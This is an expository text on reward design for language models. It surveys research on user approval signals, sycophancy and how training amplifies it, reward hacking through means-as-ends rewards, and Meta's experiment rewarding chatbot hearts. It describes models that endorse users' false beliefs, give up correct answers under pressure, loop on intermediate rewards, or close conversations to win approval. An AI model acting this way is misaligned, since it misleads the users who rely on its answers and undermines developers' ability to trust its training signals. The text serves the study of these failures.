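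### When equal weights are good enough

Choosing weights carefully may matter less than it seems. In 1979, the psychologist Robyn Dawes reviewed attempts to predict outcomes such as students' grades from several measurements. He found that standardising the measurements and adding them with equal weights often predicted new cases about as well as weights fitted by regression, provided each measurement had the right sign. Unlike equal weights, fitted weights partly reflect accidents in the data used to fit them.

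Equal weights also often produce nearly the same ranking as the ideal weights, because a case that scores well on one measurement tends to score well on the other. For example, if two standardised scores have a correlation of 0.5 and the ideal weights are 0.7 and 0.3, totals calculated with equal weights have a correlation of 0.97 with the ideal totals.

In one training experiment, having enough relevant criteria mattered more than ranking their importance. Gunjal and colleagues trained a model with their full set of criteria, labelled by importance, and it scored 37.2% on part of HealthBench. The score was 38.8% without the importance labels and 34.9% with only the essential criteria. The equal ratio in *SAVeR²* also beat the skewed ones, though the choice of benchmarks may have helped it.

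But Dawes's result concerns prediction, where the cases stay the same whatever weights the researcher uses. Training changes the model's answers to increase the reward. The first changes may raise both scores. Once no such improvements remain, raising one score means lowering the other, and the scores may become negatively correlated. The weights matter most in such cases, which training is likely to reach. In the example, if the correlation between the scores falls from 0.5 to −0.8, the correlation between the equal-weight and ideal totals falls from 0.97 to 0.64.

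Some criteria are also easier for the model to earn points on than others. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives the example of two equally weighted criteria, one for correctly deciding how urgently a patient needs care and one for including a reminder to drink water. The model may lack the medical reasoning needed for the first, but it can already write the reminder. To test this incentive, the researchers edited an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming a specific item without analysing it raised the reward considerably, while rewording an answer changed the reward by only about one point.

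Unequal weights help with this only if they reward the difficult and important criteria enough to justify the effort of meeting them. Equal weights are still a reasonable starting point when the scores have comparable scales and the designer has no good evidence for other weights. But they aren't neutral, since splitting clarity into two criteria doubles its weight. Giving equal weights to qualities that should have opposite signs, such as grounding and sycophancy, would be a serious mistake.

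### Counting the same benefit twice

A list of qualities often mixes ends with the means of achieving them. The café owner wants to make a sound decision, and a clear explanation and a list of next steps are valuable mainly because they help with that. Suppose a reward gives a weight of 0.6 to the quality of the owner's decision and 0.2 to clarity, and each point of clarity improves the decision by half a point. A point of clarity then adds 0.2 directly and 0.3 through the decision, for a total of 0.5. The reward includes the direct 0.2 even when a clearer answer doesn't improve the decision.

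Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show how badly this can go wrong when a system acts over many steps. They distinguish the reward of a situation, r, from its value, V, which also counts the benefits it is likely to lead to. A faulty reward mixes the two:

r̂ = (1 − β) r + β V

The example has three situations. The system starts in an ordinary one, where the reward is 0. From there it can move to an intermediate stage, where the reward is −1, and then to the real goal, where it receives a large reward M. It then returns to the start, where it usually has to wait a long time before it can try again.

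Suppose M is 20 and the wait averages 100 steps. A system that keeps pursuing the goal earns 19 points every 102 steps, or about 0.19 per step. If the designer sees the intermediate stage as progress and gives it a reward of 1 instead of −1, the system can earn 1 point per step by staying there forever, compared with about 0.21 for continuing to the goal. Under the true reward, staying there loses 1 point per step, the worst possible result. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any fixed amount of mixing, however small, this happens if the goal's reward is large enough and the wait long enough.

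Rewards learned from people's choices can have this fault even if nobody intends it. People prefer situations that are likely to lead to good results later, and a standard learning method may treat reaching such a situation as if it were the result. Marklund and colleagues show that when people compare single steps in this way, the method learns value instead of reward. They cite an earlier experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which a system trained on a learned reward climbed a ladder on the way to a key and stayed at the top. They also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder whose reward includes points for each short period in which a patient resists a compulsion, so it keeps producing short periods of resistance and never cures the patient.

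Marklund and colleagues say that their definition of mixing is probably too strict for real systems, and their theorem covers only the three-situation example. The endless repetition is also possible only if the system can return to the intermediate stage. A model that writes a single answer can't do that, although it can fill the answer with unnecessary next steps. The risk is greater in long conversations if the model earns a reward for each turn that seems helpful, since solving the problem would end the conversation.

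The designer can't always leave the means out of the reward. The café owner would need about thirty months to learn whether the shop paid for itself, so training has to rely on qualities that a scorer can check now. The designer can still give credit for the means only if the answer achieves their purpose, as far as a scorer can check that. In the bicarbonate question, the formula, the steps, the patient's data and the test result are all means of finding a safe dose. If those 2.7 points depended on recommending a safe dose, the dangerous answer would earn nothing.

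## What user approval measures

The café owner can react to the model's answer within seconds, long before the second shop's profits are known. That speed makes approval attractive to developers. Users also rate answers for free, on requests that matter to them, and they can rate far more answers than experts could. Whether approval belongs in a composite reward depends on what a user's click measures.

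### Thumbs, hearts and votes

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down button records a user's opinion of a single answer. Some messaging apps let users attach a heart to a message. Hearts record only positive reactions, so a missing heart could mean that the user disliked the message, was indifferent to it, or never leaves hearts. In a side-by-side vote, the user sees two answers to the same prompt and picks one. Visitors to the public website Chatbot Arena ask their own questions and vote this way on the answers, which usually come from two different models.

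Votes are the best match for training because both compare answers to the same prompt. Thumbs and hearts partly reflect the prompt. Someone who asks for a birthday poem is probably in a better mood than someone who asks about a tax demand, and a reward model trained on their ratings may learn to predict mood from the topic.

All three signals combine several judgements in one click. The café owner might press thumbs-down on the correct answer A because the division looks wrong, the answer disagrees with the plan, it sounds curt, or the news about the shop is disappointing. The developer receives the same thumbs-down in each case. Only the first reason concerns correctness, and only as it appears to the owner. A curt tone is a fault the model could fix without changing its verdict. The disappointment comes from the figures, so no honest answer could have avoided it.

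Most users never press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), which estimates software developers' satisfaction from the wording of their messages to a model, describes direct feedback as sparse. Only 32 usable messages had both an estimate and a thumbs rating. The two measures agreed more often than chance would explain, but 32 messages are far too few to train on.

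The few users who rate an answer may differ from those who don't. Suppose 1,000 users receive an answer that satisfies 60% of them, and 2% of the satisfied users and 6% of the dissatisfied ones press a button. The developer then receives 12 thumbs-up and 24 thumbs-down, an approval rate of 33%. This error matters little if the same response rates apply to every answer, since better answers still get higher approval. But the rates may depend on the answer. An answer looks better than it is if disappointed users close the window without clicking, and worse if angry users stay to press thumbs-down. The developer can't tell from the clicks which is happening.

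### Correct or incorrect, welcome or unwelcome

An answer can be correct or incorrect, and the user can welcome it or not. The table gives an invented approval score for each combination in the café example, reusing the earlier scores for A and B.

| | Welcome | Unwelcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct** | The figures support the plan, and the answer confirms it: 0.90 | The figures don't support the plan, and the answer rejects it (A): 0.35 |
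| **Incorrect** | The figures don't support the plan, but the answer confirms it (B): 0.85 | The figures support the plan, but the answer miscalculates and rejects it: 0.20 |

In both columns, the correct answer gets more approval than the incorrect one, so this owner does care about accuracy. But the model never chooses between two answers in the same column. If the figures support the plan, the correct answer is also the welcome one, and its approval is 0.70 higher than the incorrect answer's. If they don't, the incorrect answer is the welcome one, and its approval is 0.50 higher than the correct answer's.

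A check of average approval could easily miss this. If the truth is welcome in 80% of requests, correct answers get 0.8 × 0.70 − 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.46 more approval on average than incorrect ones. A developer who compared thumbs ratings with experts' verdicts would find that approval tracked accuracy well, even though it favoured the wrong answer in the 20% of requests where the truth is unwelcome. With these scores, correct answers get more approval on average until the truth is unwelcome in more than 58% of requests.

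Users underrate correct but unwelcome answers partly because they often can't verify them. The café sum is easy to check once someone has written it out, but a forecast of trade on a new street is not, and people tend to ask for advice on questions they can't settle themselves. So they judge an answer by how confident and clear it is and how well it fits what they already believe. That fit is reasonable evidence when their beliefs are well founded, but here the answer should test the owner's belief in the plan.

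The timing also works against answer A. The owner is disappointed immediately, but the benefit, avoiding a lease the business can't afford, comes months after the owner rates the answer. The owner may never see that benefit, because an owner who takes the advice doesn't open the shop and so never sees the losses. Answer B brings immediate relief, and the losses begin after the owner has given the thumbs-up.

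Data from Anthropic's chat service fits this account. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated system to look for conversations that could distort users' beliefs, or in which users handed over moral judgements or personal decisions to the model. In user-submitted feedback, all three kinds of conversation had a higher thumbs-up rate than the baseline when the system rated the potential for harm as moderate or severe. In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations, they also found users who had sent personal messages drafted by the model and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

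The regrets show that a user's later judgement can differ from the immediate one, although the regrets may not come from the same conversations as the thumbs ratings. Comparing thumbs-up rates also means comparing different conversations with different people, all of whom chose to give feedback. Some of those users may want to defer to a model, as Sharma and colleagues acknowledge. The system rated only the potential for harm, so many approved answers may have been correct. Experiments that randomly assign people to agreeable or disagreeable models avoid some of these problems.

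### What people rate highly in experiments

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On average, the models did so 49% more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had decided that every one of these posters was in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases.

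The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four such conflicts, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. One of these also varied the reply's tone, and the other varied whether participants thought a person or an AI system had written it. In the third, 800 participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a model for eight rounds. The table shows how much endorsing replies changed each rating, on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with critical ones.

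| Rating | Imagined conflict, tone varied | Imagined conflict, source varied | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
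| Likelihood of asking again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Willingness to repair covered apologising, trying to improve the situation and changing one's own behaviour. It fell by 10% to 28%, while quality ratings rose by roughly 9% to 15%. Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the conflict, and 75% of those who received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who received endorsement. A developer using only the quality ratings would have chosen the model that made people less likely to apologise.

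People in these experiments responded mainly to the endorsement itself rather than to tone. A warm, human-sounding tone had no clear effect on ratings of quality or on whether people would ask again, though it changed how endorsement affected trust in the adviser's integrity. Approval can also depend on something outside the answer, such as who people think wrote it. Participants rated the same text 0.64 points higher for quality when they believed a person had written it, about as large an effect as endorsement had in some of the experiments.

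Participants often described the models that agreed with them as "objective", "fair" or "honest". This suggests that agreement raises approval partly by making an answer look correct. If so, asking users to rate only accuracy would not remove the effect, because they would sincerely rate the answer that agrees with them as more accurate.

The experiments have two limits. First, every reply either endorsed or criticised the user, so the results show the total difference between the two but not how far each would differ from a neutral reply. Cheng and colleagues had tried neutral replies, but participants often read them as endorsement. Second, nobody established who had been at fault in the conflicts discussed in the live chats. Some participants may have been right, in which case the endorsing model was correct and the critical one was not. The imagined conflicts are better evidence about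 approval of wrong answers, though an answer counted as wrong there if a Reddit community disagreed with it.

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) looked at accuracy more directly. They used written instructions to create three versions of GPT-5.4-mini, and also tested the model without extra instructions. The "objective" version had to judge claims on their merits and change its position only for good reasons. The mildly sycophantic version had to affirm the user before raising any doubts, and the strongly sycophantic version had to agree even when it had doubts.

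All the versions answered about 53% to 54% of neutral exam questions correctly, so the instructions barely affected what the model knew. The versions differed when a simulated user repeatedly pressed them to accept wrong answers. The researchers then randomly assigned 200 people to discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, with one of the four versions. Participants then rated the model on scales from 1 to 5. The table gives these ratings as differences from the objective version's ratings, adjusted for participants' backgrounds and other factors.

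| Version | Correct answers after pressure | Respect | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | baseline for comparison | baseline for comparison |
| Ordinary | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

People rated the most accurate version lowest for both respect and satisfaction. They also trusted its information and reasoning less than the ordinary model's, by 0.52 points. The ordinary model and the two sycophantic versions got similar ratings, even though their accuracy under pressure ranged from 59.6% to 8.7%. A developer relying on these ratings would have seen no reason to prefer the ordinary model to one that abandoned nearly every correct answer.

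Participants rated respect, trust and satisfaction separately, which a thumbs-up button doesn't allow. The largest gap was in respect, which suggests that part of the problem was how the objective version treated people. Its instructions were to push back directly, point out flaws without being asked and skip unnecessary praise. Naveed and Fain say they can't separate the effect of the disagreement from the effect of how the model expressed it. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, tone mattered little compared with endorsement. But they varied how human the reply sounded, and a reply can sound neutral without being blunt. A model that disagreed more tactfully might have closed some of the gap.

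The accuracy scores and the user ratings also come from different tasks. The policy questions had no correct answers, so users had no chance to prefer a false answer to a true one. The results show that instructions that made a model more accurate under pressure also made it less pleasant to talk to. This matters to a developer choosing between models, but it is weaker evidence about how a user chooses between two answers.

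The objective version did not clearly help people more, either. Participants changed their opinions in roughly 37% of discussions, with little difference among the four versions. They lost confidence in their opinions in 13.9% of discussions with the objective version and 3.6% with the ordinary one. Losing confidence may be a healthy response to a contested question, but it may also explain some of the dissatisfaction. In a second study, 198 people revised two emails with feedback from one of the versions. Those using the objective version added about 15 words on average, compared with 7 for the mildly sycophantic one, but an automated grader rated their final emails no better. The emails were complaints about a wrong delivery and noisy neighbours, so frank criticism may have had little to improve.

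### How strongly annotators prefer agreement

Experiments like these deliberately exaggerate or remove agreement. Most pairs of answers in real training data differ in many other ways, so agreement may count for less. Sharma, Tong and colleagues made an early attempt to measure how much it counts in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). They took 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which paid workers had chosen the more helpful answer. GPT-4 compared the answers on 23 features, such as whether one was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's views. They then fitted a weight to each feature with the same formula used to fit a reward's weights to people's choices, but recorded each difference only as +1, 0 or −1. The fitted formula predicted 71.3% of choices in held-back data, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters,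 so the features captured most of what that model had learned.

Whether an answer matched the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the best predictors of whether the workers chose it. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, from 50% to 56%. The workers also tended to choose truthful answers, a preference that conflicts with favoring agreement when the user is wrong. In a separate test, Sharma and colleagues found that people usually, but not always, preferred a truthful correction to a well-written confirmation of a mistake.

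Bhattacharjee and colleagues found an overall preference for agreement in HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and, much more weakly, the Community Alignment dataset. They also examined whether the agreement was justified, using a language model to assess each user's claims and classify how strongly each answer supported or challenged them. On a test set of 299 answers, the model's judgments of inappropriate agreement matched the majority view of three of the researchers 92% of the time.

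For each of three kinds of claim, the table shows the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more agreeable minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual and valid | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Moral or interpersonal, and contested | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Moral or interpersonal, and invalid | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

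In HH-RLHF and Community Alignment, annotators had a stronger preference for agreement with valid claims than with invalid moral claims. In the table, Chatbot Arena voters' strongest preference was for agreement with invalid moral claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data doesn't support a broad claim that annotators like flattery, and the overall figures back this conclusion. In most comparisons, either both answers agreed inappropriately or neither did.

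The remaining comparisons show how well votes separate good answers from bad ones. In the first row below, only one answer in each pair agreed inappropriately. In the second, only one wrongly challenged a valid claim. The percentages, calculated from the study's published shares, show how often people preferred the faulty answer.

| Fault in one of the two answers | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
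|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed when it should not have | 58% | 55% | 50% |
| Challenged a valid claim | 41% | 26% | 39% |

This matches the pattern in the four cases. People often noticed when an answer wrongly contradicted them, but when an answer wrongly agreed with them, they rejected it only about half the time or slightly less. Other differences between the answers also affected their choices, so 58% doesn't mean that annotators wanted the false agreement. Even 50% is a poor result for a developer, though, because the votes then give no protection against the fault.

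Annotators also differ from live users. The HH-RLHF workers judged answers as if they had written the requests themselves. Community Alignment recruited annotators in five countries to study differences in values, and this purpose may have encouraged them to consider what a good answer would be. Chatbot Arena voters asked their own questions, so they come closest to the café owner, but many visit the site to compare models, and the answer matters little to them.

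The preference for agreement seems to depend on the stakes. In Chatbot Arena, it grew from 7.8 points when little depended on the user's claim to 16.3 when a lot did. In HH-RLHF, it shrank from 12.5 to 2.9. One explanation is that people with a real interest in a question find agreement more attractive, while workers playing a role take more care when the imagined consequences are serious. The datasets differ in too many other ways to confirm this, but the possibility is a reason to be wary of using annotators' votes to predict how the owner would react.

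Users who sounded open to disagreement were better judges. Chatbot Arena voters who had made an invalid claim but seemed receptive to correction preferred the less agreeable answer by 3.5 points, although users of the same kind in the other two datasets still leaned towards agreement. Approval may therefore be more trustworthy from someone who asks what is wrong with a plan than from someone who asks for confirmation.

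### Whether preferences made models sycophantic

Even if people prefer agreement, that preference may not be what made today's models sycophantic. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested whether it was, using three small models whose developers had released copies from each stage of training. They compared four versions of each model: the base model, which only continues text; the model after it had learned to imitate good answers; the model after training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers; and the final model.

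The first of three tests challenged a model's correct answers and counted how often the model switched to wrong ones. The second described a user with a stated opinion and counted how often the model took the user's side. The third measured how readily the model validated people and accepted their assumptions when they asked for advice. The figures are percentages, and higher ones mean more sycophancy.

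| Test | Model | Base | After imitation | After preferences | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning correct answers | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Siding with opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
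| Validating in advice | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

For these models, preference training was not the main source of sycophancy. It raised the score in only four of the nine rows, by an average of 4.2 points. Validation in advice had risen by 27 to 35 points by the end of imitation training. OLMo's largest later increase, from 81.8% to 93.5% on opinions, came after preference training, in a stage that rewarded answers a program could check.

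Yang and colleagues also looked for sycophancy in the training data. They found a direction in each model's internal activity that separated agreeing with the user from disagreeing, then measured how strongly training examples activated it. On average, imitation and preference data scored about equally, but the models were trained on between 7 and 43 times as many imitation examples as preference examples. The four highest-scoring datasets for each model were all imitation data. The researchers caution that these scores don't prove that a dataset caused the behaviour.

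The study is less conclusive about the overall role of people's preferences. Larger models that had already been trained on preferences wrote much of the imitation data, so the small models could have learned a tendency to agree from them. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't trace this influence. They also found that preferred answers activated the sycophancy direction more than rejected ones did in all three models' data, so the preference data did favour agreement, even if training on it changed little. The study didn't measure users' reactions, so it can't show what would happen if a developer used them directly as a reward, as OpenAI and Meta have both done.

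Bhattacharjee and colleagues found two other causes of sycophancy that don't depend on user approval. One is the wording of a rubric. They chose 20 values that seemed likely to encourage agreement, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and had a language model write two rubrics for each, one promoting the value and one promoting its opposite. The instructions did not mention sycophancy, but the rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that avoided contentious corrections, even of factual errors.

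They then trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model on each rubric with GRPO. After 1,000 steps, the models trained to promote the values gave inappropriate agreement in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% for those trained on the opposite. The gap had been only 0.3 percentage points after ten steps. The effect is small, even though the values were chosen to produce one, and 20 values picked at random had mixed effects. Still, it means that a composite reward that leaves out approval can still reward agreement if a judge of helpfulness or tone treats agreement as part of quality.

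Personal information in the prompt can also make a model agree inappropriately, without any further training. Across 14 models, placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7.0 points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different person made little difference. Changing the reward might make a model less sensitive to such information, but a developer could also leave the profile out when the user needs a factual check.

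These results weaken the claim that people's preferences are the main cause of sycophancy, but they give no reason to treat approval as a measure of correctness. When one answer in a pair agreed inappropriately, voters showed almost no preference between the two. A developer who adds approval to a composite reward therefore has to rely on the other scores to identify the correct answer, and keep approval's weight small enough that it doesn't outweigh them.

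### When approval overturns the ranking

The café example shows how small that weight has to be. If the designer adds the approval score to the grounding-heavy sum with a weight of μ, the rewards become

A: 0.80 + 0.35μ
B: 0.64 + 0.85μ
C: 0.635 + 0.50μ

B overtakes A when its lead in approval, multiplied by μ, exceeds A's lead in quality:

μ > (0.80 − 0.64) / (0.85 − 0.35) = 0.32

The other four weights add up to 1, so at this point approval has 0.32 / 1.32, or about 24%, of the total weight. That is less than grounding's share, which is still about 27%.

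Training starts to favour B at μ = 0.18, where B's reward passes the group's average, even though A still has the highest reward. Between 0.18 and 0.5, training makes both A and B more likely and C less likely. Above 0.5, A's reward falls below the average, so training makes the correct answer less likely.

The threshold depends heavily on the invented difference of 0.5 in approval, which is larger than the average differences in the experiments. Naveed and Fain found a gap in satisfaction between the ordinary and objective models of 0.64 points on a five-point scale, or 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. With that gap, μ would have to exceed 1.0 for B to win. The difference in quality ratings in the live chats run by Cheng and colleagues was 0.08 on the same scale, which puts the threshold at about 2.1. But averages over many people may understate the reaction of an owner who badly wants a second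 shop. GDPO also normalises each score separately, which enlarges small differences in approval and would remove much of the safety margin.

A's lead in quality matters just as much, and it depends on the grounding scorer. If that scorer missed half of B's problem and gave B 0.6 instead of 0.3, B's reward without approval would rise to 0.745. An approval weight of only 0.11 would then be enough to put B ahead.

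## What happens when models are trained on approval

The café calculation shows when an approval score starts to favour the wrong answer to one request. Training repeats that comparison over thousands of requests, and the model can learn a general habit of agreeing with users. The strength of the habit depends on how much the reward favours agreement, how often the model agreed before training, and how strongly training optimises the model for the reward.

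### How training amplifies a preference

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) put these three factors into a formula in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback). They analyze prompts in which the user states or implies a false belief, to determine when training makes the model endorse that belief more often.

It starts from the standard objective, which rewards high scores and penalises drift from the starting policy π₀. If training solved that problem perfectly, the new policy would be

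π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · e^(βr(x, y)) / Z

where Z rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. In this formula β measures how hard training pushes for reward. (It is the reciprocal of the drift coefficient in the objective given earlier, so a large β here means a weak penalty for drift.) With β = 1, an answer that scores one point more than another becomes 2.7 times as likely relative to it.

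Agreement with a false belief therefore rises exactly when agreeing answers tend to have a larger factor e^(βr) than correcting ones:

change in agreement = Cov(A, e^(βr)) / Z

A is 1 for an answer that agrees and 0 for one that corrects the user, and the covariance runs over the starting model's answers. Let m₁ be the average of e^(βr) over agreeing answers, m₀ the average over correcting answers, and p the share of answers that agreed before training. The share afterwards is

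p·m₁ / (p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀)

Suppose β = 1, the model agrees 40% of the time, m₁ = 3 and m₀ = 2. The new share is (0.4 × 3) / (0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 2) = 0.5, so agreement rises from 40% to 50%.

The ratio m₁/m₀, here 1.5, multiplies the odds of agreement. A model that agreed with only 2% of false beliefs would end up agreeing with about 3%. Shapira and colleagues point out that training has little agreement to amplify when a model is confident in its own knowledge.

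The reward favors agreement because the people who compared the answers favored it. Under ideal conditions, the average reward gap between agreeing and correcting answers equals the average log-odds that raters choose the agreeing one. In the HH-RLHF data, when only one of two answers agreed inappropriately, raters preferred it 58% of the time. If that figure applied to every such pair, the reward gap would be 0.32. Training on this same slight preference would raise agreement from 40% to 48% with β = 1, and to 77% with β = 5.

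The share of comparisons that agreement wins doesn't always predict whether training will make it more common. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers are plausible and beat corrections 60% of the time, while the tenth is absurd and wins only 1% of the time. Raters then choose agreement in 54% of comparisons, yet the average reward for agreeing answers is 0.09 lower than for corrections, because the absurd answers score so badly. Very light training would make agreement slightly rarer. But at β = 1, m₁ is 1.35 and m₀ is 1, so agreement rises from 40% to 47%, because training has dropped the absurd answers and kept the plausible ones. A developer who measured sycophancy from early in training could therefore see it fall before it rose.

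These formulas assume unlimited comparison data, a reward model that can represent any pattern in it, and training that reaches the optimum. Real reward models make mistakes, and real training either stops before the optimum or raises the reward by exploiting those mistakes. The result explains how a preference in the data can grow, but we can't use it to predict the size of the change in a particular model.

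Shapira and colleagues also suspect that the preference for agreement is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt rates the answers, since that person may hold the false belief in question. They did not test this. If they are right, thumbs ratings are riskier than annotators' comparisons, because nearly every thumbs rating comes from the person who asked.

### Testing the prediction

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement. They took questions about trivia and common misconceptions and added a wrong hint from the user. In one, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and guesses that it can. For each prompt, they instructed a model to write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that gave the correct answer. Three open reward models, with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, then scored the answers.

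On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. The share was similar for all three reward models, regardless of size, and slightly higher when the user challenged an answer the model had already given.

They then let a different model answer freely, scored N of its answers to each prompt, and kept the best. As N grew, the selected answer agreed with the user more often on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and less often on the others, as the theory predicts. This result is partly expected, because the same reward model both sorted the prompts and selected the answers. But the test also shows that a preference measured on answers written to instructions carried over to another model's freely written answers. A version of that second model trained with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, was also more sycophantic than the version before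 it, though this is a single comparison.

Part of the measured preference may be for style. The instruction to support the user probably produced warmer and more assertive prose than the instruction to put accuracy first, and the researchers did not control for length or sentiment. The reward also favoured agreement on only 30% to 40% of prompts, so it could raise sycophancy overall only if the differences in reward on those prompts were large or the model already tended to agree on them. Commercial developers often use larger reward models, which may detect more of the errors.

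The formula also requires some initial agreement, which models show before any preference training. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of open models, from base models to finished releases. It compared their responses to multiple-choice questions with and without a sentence such as "I think the answer is B", and measured how much the sentence reduced the correct answer's lead over the suggested one. The answer changes only if the reduction is at least as large as the lead. If the correct answer leads by 2 points of log-odds, a claim that reduces the lead by 1.5 doesn't change the answer. A finished model can therefore give the user's claim as much weight as its base model does, but change its answers less often because it was more certain at the start.

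Every base model already gave weight to such claims, and more weight to a professor's than to an unreliable person's. But when the user replied only "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models largely kept their answers. Every later version dropped its answer more often than its base model did, even on questions where the two were equally certain.

By contrast, base models gave in most often in the similar test by Yang and colleagues. The results probably differ because Yao and colleagues used a bare objection, whereas Yang and colleagues had a strong language model write rebuttals that began with a simple objection, then added a justification and then a citation. A base model may ignore disagreement but still follow an argument. Neither set of results shows how much training on approval adds to the models' existing tendency to agree.

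### Meta's experiment with hearts

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained versions of its Meta AI chatbot to earn more hearts and tested them on real users. Users can leave a heart by pressing and holding a message, and they do so on about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages.

The team chose hearts partly because they were associated with continued use. When the share of hearts on a user's first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. For thumbs-up, the odds were 5% higher. These are only correlations, and people who enjoy talking to a chatbot are likely both to leave hearts and to come back.

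The team built its heart model from Llama 3 8B, using a million examples, 10% of which had received a heart. The model predicted the chance that a response would receive a heart, given the conversation so far. It ranked a message with a heart above one without about 85% of the time. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts in live tests. However, those versions had not trained on the score, so they could not have learned to exploit its weaknesses.

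Hearts come from separate conversations, so the heart model is never trained on two answers to the same prompt. To check whether this mattered, Han and colleagues took a public dataset of paired answers, kept one answer at random from each pair, and labelled it as accepted or rejected. A reward model trained on these single answers ranked pairs only about 3% less accurately than one trained on the full pairs. But each prompt was equally likely to supply an accepted or a rejected answer, so the prompt gave no clue to the label. In real conversations, hearts partly reflect the prompt. The test therefore shows that training on single answers can work, but not that the heart model can distinguish a good answer from one that got a heart because the prompt was cheerful.

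The chatbot was a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. The team kept the weight on helpfulness at 0.7 and the weight on safety at 0.3, and set the weight on hearts to 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each reward model scored answers to its own set of prompts, so the weights balanced the objectives across prompts. An answer to a prompt from the heart set did not also need a good helpfulness score.

Meta then randomly assigned users to the three versions and collected at least a million prompts for each.

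| | Heart weight 0 | Heart weight 0.1 | Heart weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts from users, compared with weight 0 | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Heart model's average score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| False refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

A 28% increase from such a low base means about 280 more hearts per million messages. The 95% confidence interval is 19% to 37%, and for the smaller weight it is 0.7% to 19%. Both intervals are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though many users sent several. The larger effect is almost certainly real, but the evidence for the smaller one is weaker.

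Han and colleagues describe the drops in helpfulness as 4% and 16%. Those percentages mean little, because scores learned from comparisons have no natural zero, but the differences between scores are easier to interpret. A gap of 0.25 implies that annotators would prefer the original chatbot's answer to that of the chatbot trained most heavily on hearts about 56% of the time, which is a moderate loss for a general-purpose chatbot. Safety violations rose by about 1.4 percentage points, but they rose no more when hearts had the larger weight than when they had the smaller one, so the link to hearts is less clear. Han and colleagues say in places that training maintained helpfulness and safety, which their own table doesn't quite support.

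The most visible change was a more cheerful tone, with more exclamation marks. Response length hardly changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions and tended to end conversations, sometimes with phrases like "Bye! Sending Love!" One responded to a greeting by saying how nice the chat had been. The version with the largest weight repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish.

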